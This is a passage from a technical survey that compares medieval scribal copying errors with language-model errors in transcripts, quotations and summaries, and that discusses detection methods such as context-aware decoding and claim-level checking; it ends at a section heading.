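Other errors came from the shapes of the letters. In the Civil font, *т* often has three legs and looks like *ш*, and several models confused the two. The most common substitution, a single-dotted *i* for *ï*, could have either cause. The second dot may be hard to see in a worn print, but the single-dotted form may also be more familiar to the models because later Russian printing used it. Changing the input could show which cause is responsible.

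| Change to the input | If the model misread the shape | If the model wrote what it expected |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a correct typed text instead of an image | The error disappears | The error remains |
| Print the same letters in an invented word | The error remains | The error becomes rarer |
| Name a different period in the instruction | The error remains | The error changes |

Levchenko came close to the first test by asking models to correct transcriptions without the page images. The transcriptions consistently got worse, so models evidently introduce errors even when they have no image to misread. But the transcriptions already contained mistakes, and the results don't show which of the new errors were archaic letters. Models given both the image and a transcription did no better than when they transcribed the page directly.

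### Correctors that damage correct text

In proofreading, the user sometimes wants an odd word replaced with the expected one. But in a speech transcript, a rare name that the recognizer got right can look as odd as a common word it got wrong. A corrector that receives only the transcript cannot check the recording to find out which it is.

*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) warns that the usual measure, the word error rate, hides the damage. Suppose a corrector is given a 1,000-word transcript with 50 wrong words, and it repairs 30 of them but spoils 20 words that were right. The error rate still falls from 5 to 4 percent, which looks like a modest improvement. The paper recommends also reporting a break-rate, the share of correct material that the corrector spoils. Counted by words, the break-rate here would be 20 out of 950, or 2.1 percent. The 20 new errors may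 also do more harm than the 20 original errors that remain, because a plausible replacement is harder to notice than a misheard word, which often looks wrong.

Models may make fewer unnecessary changes if a separate step first identifies the words to change. *MultiLexNorm++* (2026) tested models on converting informal spelling into standard spelling in several languages. Changing a word that the annotators left alone, which the paper calls overnormalization, was the second most common type of error, after choosing the wrong replacement. When the researchers added new Asian languages, overnormalization was the only type of error that did not increase. They think this is probably because a separate step first identified the words that needed changing.

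Another safeguard is to keep the original by default. The system in *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) accepts a corrected transcript only if it passes two checks, and otherwise returns the input unchanged. When simply told to correct the text, models had sometimes expanded it, repeated a word many times or returned nothing. A program can easily catch these failures, but a single plausible substitution is much harder to detect and will pass a check that only tests whether the result reads well.

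### Altered quotations in news answers

An otherwise acceptable paraphrase becomes a corruption when it is put in quotation marks, because readers expect quoted words to be exact. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check more than 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. The journalists found significant problems with direct quotations in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that contained them. The share was 20 percent for Gemini and 4 percent for Copilot, which quoted least often.

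These figures include quotations that the assistants invented or attributed to the wrong person. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide to the study, distinguishes these from altered quotations, which partly match what someone really said. Only altered quotations belong to this class.

In one of them, a union leader had complained to the BBC of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". It also changed "can't afford" to "cannot withstand", which is not a more common phrase. These changes all make spoken English more formal. Gemini made a similar change when it quoted a French radio programme. The speaker had said "c'était pas", without the *ne* that written French requires, and Gemini wrote "ce n'est pas".

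Other alterations resemble harmonization, in which copyists change a passage to match a similar one they remember. Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, called the American tariffs "a very stupid thing to do", but ChatGPT quoted him as calling them a "stupid trade war". The journalist who checked the answer thought the error probably came from several news outlets that had used wording similar to the misquotation.

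The assistants also replaced distinctions that mattered. A British law made it illegal to sell or supply disposable vapes, but Gemini's answer made it illegal to buy them. A Spanish source suggested that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "preparation", and ChatGPT's answer had "experience". (The toolkit itself misspells his surname as "Barella", which is the name of a well-known Italian footballer.)

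Out-of-date facts in news answers resemble the swapped names in NQ-Swap. In late May 2025, Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death in April. The date must have come from a recent page, while the statement that he was pope probably came from training or from an older page. The study can't determine which, because the assistants searched for their own sources. Among answers that the BBC itself checked, the share with significant accuracy problems did fall, from 31 percent in an earlier round to 25 percent.

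Altered quotations are among the easiest corruptions to detect. A program can search the source for the exact words between the quotation marks and remove the marks if it doesn't find them. The search should ignore differences in spacing and apostrophe shape, and it works only if the quotation and the source are in the same language.

### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues proposed a method that reduces the influence of training while the model writes. Context-aware decoding computes the logits with and without the source at every step and combines them:

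adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × logit with the source − *a* × logit without it

This equals the ordinary logit plus *a* times the amount by which the source raises it. With *a* = 0, the model writes as usual. In the parish example, the source raises the logit of "limewashed" by 5.5 and that of "whitewashed" by 2.0, so a larger *a* favours "limewashed". The table adds a third candidate, "conduit", which occurs just before this point in the source but makes no sense here.

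| Next word | With the source | Without it | Adjusted, *a* = 0.5 | Adjusted, *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whitewashed | 9.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| limewashed | 8.5 | 3.0 | 11.25 | 14.0 |
| conduit | 6.0 | −4.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 |

Any *a* above about 0.14 puts "limewashed" ahead of "whitewashed". At 0.5 the model copies the source correctly. At 1 it writes "which the sexton had conduit", because the formula raises the score of a word that is unlikely without the source, even if it is unlikely for a good reason.

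Shi and colleagues used *a* = 1 for sources that contradict the model and 0.5 for summaries. On NQ-Swap, LLaMA-30B's answers matched the altered document 37.7 percent of the time, up from 9.6 percent. Its score on MemoTrap rose from 25.8 to 50.6 percent. For summaries of news articles, an automatic score for factual consistency rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The one exception was FLAN-T5, which did slightly worse than before on the unaltered documents.

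Jiang and colleagues showed that this exception matters when they tested the method with *a* = 1 on questions that their four models got wrong from memory but could answer from a correct document. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 89.5 percent with ordinary decoding to 25.8 percent with context-aware decoding, and the other three models also got worse. The resulting errors would be new corruptions in a rewritten text. Qwen cut answers short, so that "Greenland shark" became "Greenland". Llama3-8B gave the right answer but then kept copying from the document, and Mistral-7B sometimes produced rows of underscores.

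The method is therefore useful when the source has raised the probability of the right word, but not enough for the model to choose it. When the model already follows the source, the adjustment can only distort the output. The method also does not fix eye-skip, because both competing continuations come from the source.

Later variants are meant to intervene only where needed. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) treats tokens differently depending on whether source and training conflict. *CoCoA* (2025) also adjusts the strength from token to token, because a fixed *a* is too strong where the two agree and too weak where they differ only slightly. *CoRect* (2026) changes the model's internal numbers instead of choosing the output token directly. In one example, direct decoding turned Lady Gaga into "liba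 Gaga", and *CoRect* avoided this.

At each step, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose compares the model's highest token probability when the source is included with its highest when the source is left out. If the probability is higher with the source, the method strengthens the source's influence, and otherwise it weakens it. With this method, the share of cases in which the models resisted a false document rose from between 1 and 5 percent to between 16 and 33 percent.

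That helps when answering questions from unreliable documents, but it would be a defect in a copyist, because it can change the source's "Lyon" back to "Paris". On questions the models could answer only from the document, the method beat ordinary decoding for Llama3-8B but did slightly worse for the other three models. All these methods also need the model's logits or internal numbers, so users of commercial services that return only text can't apply them.

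### Detecting a replacement by expectation

The same comparison can serve as a detector after the text is finished. Alignment first finds the places where the output has a different word from the source. For each of them, a program then calculates

*D* = log P(output word) − log P(source word)

where both probabilities come from a model that has the instruction and the preceding output but not the source. (The source margin in CopyGen compares the source's token with its rivals while the source is present, so it can't isolate this expectation.) For "whitewashed" and "limewashed", *D* is 7.0 − 3.0 = 4.0. Without the source, the wrong word is about 55 times as probable as the right one (*e*⁴ ≈ 55), and the program flags it. If the model had written "Tom" for "Ida", *D* would probably be close to zero, which would point to a wrong connection instead.

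The researcher has to keep the instruction when calculating the probabilities. If the words "Old Russian" were removed along with the source, the omegas in Levchenko's transcriptions would look improbable, and the detector would miss them. For a word of several tokens, the researcher needs the combined probability of all its tokens. This tends to make long and rare words look improbable, so the detector will flag many replacements of such words, whatever caused them.

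A high *D* alone is weak evidence of corruption, because almost any replacement for a very rare word is more probable than the word itself, and a good paraphrase will contain many such replacements. A researcher should compare the *D* values of corruptions with those of permitted changes to equally rare words. If 70 percent of the corruptions and 65 percent of the permitted changes exceed the detector's threshold, *D* does little to distinguish them.

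Valid corrections cause the false alarms that are hardest to eliminate. Changing "teh" to "the" gives a very high *D*, and changing the year of the invasion of Sicily from 331 to 831 might too. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, checking whether the document changed the model's preferred token was barely better than chance at showing whether to trust the document or the model's memory. Comparing the model's confidence with and without the document worked better, but confidence can't show whether the user wanted a correction.

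An editor who suspects a mistake in a manuscript can propose a correction in a note, where readers can judge it. A model can do the same by keeping "331" in the text and listing "831?" separately, so that a wrong suggestion doesn't corrupt the copy.

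## Adding material the source does not contain

Later copyists moved many marginal notes, or glosses, into the text, probably including the explanation of the waters of Bethesda. Once there, a gloss looks like the author's own words, and an editor can remove it with confidence only if another copy lacks it.

Harmonization can also lengthen a text, as when copyists added words they remembered from a parallel passage. Luke's version of the Lord's Prayer is shorter than Matthew's, but many manuscripts of Luke include "thy will be done" and "deliver us from evil", which the copyists knew from Matthew.

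Other additions came from a second manuscript. At the end of Luke's gospel, some copies have the disciples "blessing God" and others "praising God". Many later copies have "praising and blessing God", apparently because someone who knew both versions kept both. Philologists call such mixing contamination. It makes an editor's work much harder, because editors normally infer from shared errors that two manuscripts have a common ancestor, and a borrowed reading can lead them to infer a relationship that never existed.

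### Explanations, familiar patterns and other documents

Each of these additions has a counterpart in language models. Like the author of a gloss, a model may explain something from general knowledge, so that the lead in the parish paragraph becomes "lead, which is poisonous". It may complete a familiar pattern, as in "until 1911, when the mains arrived", because histories of old water supplies often continue that way. It may also carry material over from another document in its context window. If the user has uploaded a report about arsenic in a neighbouring parish, arsenic may turn up in the summary of this one. (A remembered fact that displaces one in the source, such as B.B. King's 15 Grammys, is a replacement and not an addition.)

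Explanations of common terms are usually true, since many training texts contain them, but a completed pattern describes what is typical and may be wrong in a particular case. Many parishes did get mains water, but this one may have dug a well. *Averaging Bias* (2026) lists two additions that look like completed patterns. A summary of advice on git, a program that tracks versions of code, included an instruction to run a particular command after returning to an earlier version. The source discussed returning to an earlier version but did not give that instruction. A summary of a meeting about the design of a remote control listed screen size and speech recognition as important features, though the transcript mentioned neither.

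A researcher can find out where an addition came from by changing the input. If arsenic disappears from the summary when the researcher removes the neighbouring parish's report, it came from that report. If the researcher replaces "lead" with an invented substance, the model has no knowledge it can use to explain that substance. The summary should still say that the mains arrived in 1911, because that addition depends on the kind of story, not on any fact about lead.

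### When a true addition is a corruption

True additions count as corruptions mainly because readers credit them to the source. A historian who reads that the mains arrived in 1911 may cite the parish record for it, although the record contains no evidence of that date. Additions can also create false agreement between sources. If a model summarizes two independent records and adds the same fact from its training to both summaries, the reader will think that both records confirm it.

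But added background can help readers understand a text. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read summaries of health research. Each person read three written by experts and three that a model had adapted to questions that person had just asked a chatbot. They understood the adapted summaries better and rated them higher.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from added background. Participants had already discussed the research with the chatbot and always read the expert summaries first, so practice may also have helped. Chan and colleagues also found that adapting summaries to a reader can increase the risk of hallucination, which is content that the source contradicts or doesn't support.

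Whether an addition is acceptable depends on what the task permits. A request for a summary in plain language permits "lead, which is poisonous", because it explains a word in the source, but not "when the mains arrived", which is a new claim about this parish. If it is unclear whether an addition is permitted, the model can mark it. Editions of the King James Bible use italics for words the translators supplied, and a model could put its explanations in brackets or in a separate note.

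### How often summaries contain unsupported statements

The software company Vectara has ranked models since 2023 by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. Its current dataset has more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some of them 32,000 tokens long. Vectara instructs the models not to make inferences or use outside knowledge, so adding even a true explanation breaks the rules. A detection model called HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

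When Vectara introduced this dataset in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent of summaries. The rate was 13.6 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, then new, and above 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. More capable models evidently don't always stay closer to the source. They may draw more of the inferences that the instruction forbids, but the leaderboard doesn't test this explanation. Rates were higher for long and technical articles. All these models now have stronger successors, so the figures serve only as a baseline for 2026 models.

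A rate per summary is also very different from a rate per sentence. In the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, 1.47 percent of sentences were unsupported. If these occurred independently, about 35 percent of the notes, at 29 sentences each, would contain at least one (1 − 0.9853^29 ≈ 0.35).

HHEM flags contradictions as well as additions, and it makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of faithful summaries, more than half of a measured rate of 3.3 percent would be false alarms. Vectara developed the model judge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* because existing detectors had limitations.

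Other tests give very different figures. One part of Google's FACTS benchmark tests grounding, which means keeping to a supplied document. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores of 69.6 percent for GPT-5, 69.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus. Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give hallucination rates comparable to Vectara's, because the tasks and scoring differ.

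*Faithful by Design* (2026), which tested a model from that year and two older ones, suggests that additions remain a leading problem. One annotator scored Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness, using 51 outputs about clinical trials. Unsupported claims had the worst average score, 1.55, compared with 2.73 for the accuracy of statistics. The pattern of scores was broadly similar across the three models. The scores rank the problems but don't measure what share of the claims had no support.

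### Leakage between documents

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring leakage between documents. They used artificial news articles and conversations that other researchers had generated from lists of facts, so they knew which facts each document contained. They sampled 500 sets each of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents. Five models then listed what each set reported on a given subtopic. In another version of the task, the models had to list only facts that at least two documents shared.

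In summaries written by language models, up to 45 percent of the statements about news and up to 75 percent of those about conversations matched none of the expected facts, but few were invented. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 statements from summaries of two documents and found that most of the faulty ones were too general, repetitive or off the subtopic. Fabrications made up less than 9 percent of each model's errors in the news summaries.

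The results for shared facts are the most relevant to leakage. In the news summaries, 59 to 67 percent of all errors were facts from one document that the models listed as shared by several. This resembles contamination between manuscripts, because the reader can no longer tell how many independent sources support a statement.

When the models listed everything on the subtopic, going from 2 to 10 documents changed the share of wrong statements by about 5 percentage points or less for most models, and by up to 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With more documents, the models also missed more of the expected facts.

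Belem and colleagues also traced wrong statements to their origin by searching the input documents for matching 50-character strings. In three of the five models, errors came slightly more often from the last documents. This method would miss facts that a model paraphrased.

In a further test, none of the documents discussed the requested subtopic, so the correct answer was "No insights found". GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway in about 79 percent of cases and GPT-4o in about 44 percent. Models did this more often as the number of documents increased. All five models in the study are now obsolete, and newer ones may behave better.

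A researcher could test for leakage directly by having a model summarize one document while an irrelevant one is also in the context window. If, to use made-up figures, arsenic appeared 12 times in 1,000 summaries of the parish paragraph when the neighbouring parish's report was present and never when it was absent, that would be good evidence of leakage. An invented name would be a better marker than arsenic, because the model could hardly have learned it in training.

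### Checking an output claim by claim

Claim-level checking can detect additions of any origin, because it compares every statement in the output with the source. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the parish paragraph without any background, and a model writes:

> The parish drew its water from a cistern below the church until 1911, when the mains arrived. After a flood, Ida Marsh, a chemist, found lead, which is poisonous, in two of nine samples. Two siblings tested the water.

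The checker first splits the summary into claims that make sense on their own. "A chemist", for example, becomes "Ida Marsh was a chemist". It then retrieves the source passages most relevant to each claim by matching words or comparing embeddings. An entailment checker or a model judge decides whether these passages support the claim.

| Claim | Relevant source sentences | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
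| The parish drew its water from a cistern below the church until 1911 | 1 | Supported |
| The mains arrived in 1911 | 1 | Unsupported |
| Ida Marsh found lead in two of nine samples after a flood | 2 | Supported |
| Ida Marsh was a chemist | 2 | Unsupported |
| Lead is poisonous | 2 and 4 | Unsupported, but true |
| Two siblings tested the water | 2 and 3 | Supported |

Finally, the checker reports the unsupported share of the claims (1 minus the support score), which is 3/6 or 50 percent here.

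You can't tell from the source alone that lead is poisonous, so the "true" in the table requires checking a reference work. The check is useful because a user may want to keep a true explanation but will probably want to delete the invented profession.

### Where claim-level checking goes wrong

The unsupported share depends on how finely the checker splits the text. The checker could split the cistern claim into two (its use until 1911 and its location) and Ida's result into three (the flood, the number of samples and the two with lead). The same summary would then have nine claims, and the unsupported share would fall from 50 to 33 percent.

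Models differ considerably in how many claims they extract from a text. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted 22.4 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b extracted 14.0. Three unsupported claims would be 13 percent of GPT-4o's total and 21 percent of Gemma-27b's. Comparisons between models therefore need the same claim extractor for every output.

Splitting a summary into claims can also introduce errors. To make "Two siblings tested the water" clear on its own, a splitter might add a date, giving "Two siblings tested the water in 1911". The checker would then reject a claim that the summary never made. If the splitter leaves sentences whole, the checker can miss a small addition, such as "a chemist", among the supported details. *Averaging Bias* argues that human judgments have a related weakness, since a faithfulness label may not reflect errors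 in individual parts of a text.

Some claims need several passages to support them. The second sentence of the parish paragraph shows that Ida tested the water, and the third shows that her brother did. A checker that retrieves only one of these sentences may wrongly reject the claim about two siblings.

B and colleagues showed annotators three source sentences for each summary sentence instead of one, and found that retrieving more passages helps but brings in weaker evidence. According to one summary, Arabs considered the soles of shoes the ultimate insult. The best-matching source sentence supported this, but in lower-ranked sentences the worst insult was throwing a shoe or hitting someone with one. Other contradictions arose because news articles from different dates reported different facts.

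A checker can also approve material that has leaked from one document into the summary of another. If it searches both parish reports, it will find support for the claim about arsenic and pass it, even though the claim appears in the summary of the wrong parish. The checker must search only the documents that the statement is supposed to describe.

Plausible inferences are the hardest to judge. Most readers would accept that the vestry tap was shut, because the parish paragraph reads "except in the vestry, the taps stayed open". They would probably also accept "Tom Marsh", though a brother can have a different surname. Whether the surname passes depends on how strict the checker is. A separate label for likely inferences lets the user decide whether to accept them, and it keeps disagreements about them from changing the unsupported share.

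### Citing a passage for each claim

A model can also collect its evidence before it writes. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes CAMS, a system that does this for summaries of several news articles. A model breaks each article into claims and copies a quotation that supports each one. An ordinary program then searches the article for the quotation and records its position, because models often miscount positions. If the program finds no sufficiently close match, it drops the claim.

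CAMS next groups claims from different articles that state the same fact. An entailment checker must confirm that the claims imply each other, because claims with similar wording, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed", can state different facts. A ranking program selects the important and well-supported groups. The model then writes the summary from the selected claims alone and ends every sentence with claim labels that lead back to the quotations.

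In a last check, CAMS compares each finished sentence, and each separate fact in it, with the cited passages. Checking the facts separately is meant to catch additions such as "a chemist". It repairs sentences that fail or, if that doesn't work, deletes them.

Guan had three annotators judge 255 claims from each of three systems. They found that 89 percent of the claims from CAMS were fully supported. The figure was 82 percent for a method that selects source passages before writing but doesn't turn them into claims, and 68 percent for a model that wrote its summary directly and cited whole passages.

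Checking a claim took 9 seconds with CAMS and 31 seconds with the direct summary, mostly because CAMS's citations were shorter. But CAMS costs about eight times as much to run and takes 65 seconds longer per summary, so it saves time overall only if a reader checks at least three claims (3 × 22 = 66 seconds).

CAMS guarantees that every sentence links to a real passage, but not that the passage supports the sentence. *CiteVQA* (2026) tested 20 models on questions about images of document pages and found that they often answered correctly but cited the wrong source location. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 76.0 on the benchmark's attribution measure, while the best open model scored 22.5. Attribution was hardest when the evidence came from several documents.

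Adding citations after the summary is finished works less well. When Guan changed CAMS to do this and left the other steps the same, citation precision fell only from 84 to 79 percent, but 11 percent of the sentences had no adequate citation. A user could delete those sentences, though some may be faithful.

### Keeping documents separate

The simplest protection against leakage is to process each document in its own context window, so the model can't copy details from the others. CAMS extracts claims from each article separately, and Belem and colleagues suggest summarizing documents one at a time before combining the results.

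*When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that models make more errors when working with large collections of documents. The researchers inserted three out-of-place statements into each of a set of business and medical documents and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. It found 18 of 30 in two small batches, but only 4 of 144 in 48 documents divided into six batches. In the larger test, it mostly listed passages that nobody had inserted.

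But batch size alone probably doesn't explain the result. The six batches had eight documents each, and the model found 15 of 21 in a small batch that had seven. It did no better with single documents, finding 3 of 6. The experiment tested detection, not summarizing, so it provides little evidence of how far separation would reduce leakage.

Processing documents separately adds work when they overlap, because a person or program has to recognize that two of them report the same fact. Guan tested this on facts supported by at least two articles. CAMS identified 64 percent of the supporting articles, but only 31 percent without the step that groups equivalent claims. Grouping also makes disagreements visible. In a set of news stories with known conflicts, CAMS reported both sides and their sources for 61 percent of the conflicts, compared with 18 percent for the model that summarized everything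 at once.

### Writing only from quoted evidence

B and colleagues tested a simpler method with GPT-3.5. A program called occams copied important sentences word for word from the source, and the model rewrote them as a readable paragraph without adding information. The researchers compared these hybrid summaries with ones GPT-3.5 wrote from the full documents. For each summary sentence, another program then proposed three sentences as support, and annotators judged whether they supported or contradicted it.

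The hybrid summaries were easier to link to evidence in all three collections. For news articles, annotators marked contradictions in 5.6 percent of judgments of hybrid summaries and 13.3 percent of judgments of direct summaries. For short reports about disasters, many of them from social media, the rate was 8.9 percent for both kinds.

Part of the advantage may come from the test itself. For a hybrid summary, the program looked for evidence only in the extract, which usually had about five sentences for the news articles. Choosing three sentences from five is much easier than finding three in ten articles. Annotators could also confirm that the model had paraphrased an extract faithfully without noticing that the extract had lost important context.

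This kind of method needs exact quotations, because a program can check them by searching the source and can't check a reworded fact that way. When Asgari and colleagues had a model write notes from its own list of short facts, major inventions increased. In Guan's tests, 97 percent of the main model's quotations matched the source, but only about 90 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's did.

As with markers for copying, the program should reject a quotation that occurs more than once, such as "tested the water after the". The prompt should also allow the model to leave a question unanswered. Vectara's instruction includes a fixed sentence for texts that a model can't summarize, and a prompt that asks for Ida's profession should include a similar one, such as "The source does not say."

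## Attaching facts to the wrong person, time or relation

A model that writes only from quoted evidence can still combine that evidence incorrectly. Every word in "Tom found lead in two of nine samples" comes from the parish paragraph, but Ida found the lead.

### Transposition and reversal in manuscripts

Transposition, the nearest scribal counterpart, usually does less harm. Young (1965), in *Some Types of Scribal Error in Manuscripts of Pindar*, catalogued errors in sixteen manuscripts of the Greek poet's odes. Most of the transpositions swap two neighbouring words, and the sense usually survives because Greek shows who did what mainly by word endings. In one exception, a scribe copying Pindar's description of men as wise, and strong with their hands, swapped "wise" and "with their hands", which separates the strength from the hands.

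Dividing words in the wrong place can change the sense. Ancient scribes wrote Greek without spaces, so later copyists had to decide where each word ended. One manuscript of Pindar has *apo damou* ("from the people") for *apodamou* ("away from home"), and *eperota*, a form of the verb "to ask", for *ep' Eurota* ("by the Eurotas", a river). Copyists of plays could also easily give a line to the wrong character, because ancient books often marked a change of speaker with only a dash or a colon.

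Scribes also borrowed details from nearby events in the story. *Scribal Habits in Greek New Testament Manuscripts* (Wilson, 2011) attributes many such changes to copyists on "auto-pilot", whose minds drifted back or ahead.

Polar errors, such as "often" for "seldom" in Theognis, reverse the meaning. Young found a small one in Pindar, where a scribe confused the two particles that introduce the halves of a contrast. Misreading can also cause a reversal. Another scribe turned "fruitful" (*eukarpos*) into "barren" (*akarpos*), which Young attributes to handwriting in which *eu* looked like *a*. A language model can't misread typed letters, but it can reverse a comparison by swapping the things compared.

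### Wrong connections in a summary

The parish paragraph is short, but a summary can misconnect its facts in several ways.

| Error | Invented summary | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names | Tom found lead after the flood. | Ida found it. |
| Wrong number | Ida found lead in nine samples. | She found it in two of the nine. |
| Wrong order | Ida found lead, but it had gone by the time Tom tested. | The paragraph doesn't say which test came first. |
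| Merged sentences | The sexton limewashed the conduit in 1911. | The year belongs to the cistern. |
| Wrong pronoun reference | The parish drew its water from a cistern. The sexton limewashed it. | The sexton limewashed the conduit. |
| Reversal | The taps stayed shut, except in the vestry. | They stayed open, except in the vestry. |

The pronoun error occurs because the summary omits the conduit, so "it" can only refer to the cistern. The error about order comes from treating the order in which the source mentions two events as the order in which they happened.

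### The annotated errors in five abstracts

Recent models still make these errors. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared summaries by people and by models. They then gave the full text of their own paper, which was not yet public, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. They told the models to preserve technical terms and quantities and to add no claims of their own. Liu and colleagues checked the abstracts against the paper and found eight errors, with at least one in each abstract.

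They labelled two of the eight as inverted findings. GPT's abstract named Claude as the model with the smallest gap to the human summaries in the human evaluation, followed by GPT, but in the paper GPT has the smallest gap. The names and the ranking both come from the source, and only the link between them is wrong. The paper presents these gaps in a grid with the systems' names along two sides, so the model may also have misread the grid.

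The other inversion concerns models scoring their own summaries. According to Gemini's abstract, this mainly inflates scores for informativeness and faithfulness, not for coherence and conciseness. Liu and colleagues state the reverse, but their figures partly support Gemini's version. Including self-judgments shifted the comparison with human summaries in the models' favour by an average of 0.14 points for faithfulness, 0.08 for coherence, 0.07 for conciseness and 0.06 for informativeness across the five models. However, the shift put some models ahead of the human summaries only for coherence and conciseness. Someone checking the abstract against the paper's table could therefore reach a different verdict from someone checking it against the prose.

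Qwen's abstract attaches the upper limit of an overall range to a single method and makes up the lower limit. The paper reports that human summaries led by 0.04 to 0.13 on average across four fact-checking methods, but Qwen wrote that the lead was greatest on one of them, SAFE, at "0.08 to 0.13".

The other five errors fit other classes better. For example, "FactCheck" replaced the less familiar name "FaStFact", and Kimi added the claim that GPT and Claude had the most similar styles. Five abstracts of one paper are too few to estimate how common each class is.

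### Wrong speakers and wrong order in meetings

A meeting summary must also connect each statement to the person who made it. Ramnath and colleagues label summaries that swap speakers separately from those that put the turns of a conversation in the wrong order. The distinction is useful because a summary can name every speaker correctly and still make an answer seem to have prompted the question.

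The largest counts come from answers to questions rather than summaries. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, built a system that asks a model questions about a meeting transcript and then focuses on the kinds it answers badly. They ran it on 20 transcripts with three OpenAI models and collected 1,049 faulty answers, which a language model sorted into categories. Of these, 168 (16.0 percent) attributed a statement to the wrong participant, 90 (8.6 percent) invented or reversed the order of events, and 42 distorted someone's reasons, for instance by saying that a person objected to a design because of cost when they had objected to its look.

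Their percentages and totals imply the following approximate counts for each model, which answered roughly 3,400 questions.

| Model | Faulty answers | Wrong speaker | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 523 | 102 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 349 | 47 | 29 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 177 | 19 | 15 |

The strongest model made about a fifth as many speaker errors as the weakest, but about a third as many ordering errors. The system searched for difficult questions and asked each model different ones, so these results don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

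Design meetings with four speakers produced more faulty answers of all kinds than parliamentary sessions with 7 to 105, where people speak in formal turns, so the number of people present doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. Khairy and colleagues associate the higher rate with informal discussion that changes topic quickly, which may also make it harder to track who said what.

The transcript may also name the wrong speaker before any model summarizes it. A summary that repeats the error is faithful to its source but still misinforms the reader. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by letting people correct speaker labels during the meeting.

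Flashbacks make it harder for a summary to keep events in order. Liu and colleagues found that model summaries follow the source's order more closely than human summaries do. This is safe when the source is chronological, but when it isn't, a summary that drops "three years earlier" turns the flashback into the next event. In *Reading Subtext* (2024), Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues asked nine writers to judge summaries of their own unpublished stories, some with scrambled timelines. Each of the three models tested, all now obsolete, made faithfulness errors in over half of its summaries, though that figure includes every kind of faithfulness error, not just errors of order.

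### How a model finds what belongs together

A likely cause of these errors is that a model compressing a text has to reconstruct relations that the source's word order would have preserved. When a model copies the sentence about Tom, "drought" and "none" follow his name because they follow it in the source. To write "Ida found lead and Tom didn't", the model has to retrieve each person's result separately, and it can confuse the two because they are similar.

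Researchers call the link between a person and a detail a binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, use bindings to answer questions about lists. They distinguish three signals:

- The positional signal indicates the place in the list, such as the second pair.
- The lexical signal uses the word in the question to find its partner, as "Ann" leads to what Ann loves.
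- The reflexive signal points directly at the answer word.

Normally all three lead to the same answer, so the researchers made them conflict. In the first prompt, Ann loved ale, Joe loved jam, Pete loved pie and Tim loved tea, and the question was what Tim loved. In the second, Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie, Pete loved jam and Tim loved tea, and the question was what Ann loved. The researchers copied the model's internal numbers at the end of the second prompt into its run on the first. If the model then answers "jam", it has followed the position, because Ann is second in the second prompt and jam is second in the first. "Ale" means it followed Ann's name, and "pie" means it followed the pointer to the answer.

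In lists of 20 groups with three linked items each, the positional signal was strong at both ends but accounted for only about 20 percent of a small model's answers in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups close to the indicated position. The researchers summarized this with a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group *i*:

score(*i*) = *a* × N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *b* [if *i* = *l*] + *c* [if *i* = *r*]

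Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the places indicated by the positional, lexical and reflexive signals, and *a*, *b* and *c* are their weights. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, and its width σ is greater in the middle of the list. The formula's predictions had a similarity of about 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that used only the exact position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely.

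Some invented weights show why width matters. Suppose *a* is 20 and the other signals are absent. With σ = 0.5, the right item leads its neighbour by 13.8, so a mix-up is almost impossible. With σ = 3, the lead is 0.14, and the right item is only 1.15 times as probable. Adding a lexical signal of 5 raises this lead to 5.14 and makes the right item about 170 times as probable as its neighbour.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also added up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups. The lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly disappeared for most of the first half of the list. Long documents should therefore cause more mix-ups, mainly between neighbouring items. But the experiment used simple lists and questions, so it doesn't show that summaries contain the same mix-ups.

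### Wrong answers despite the right binding

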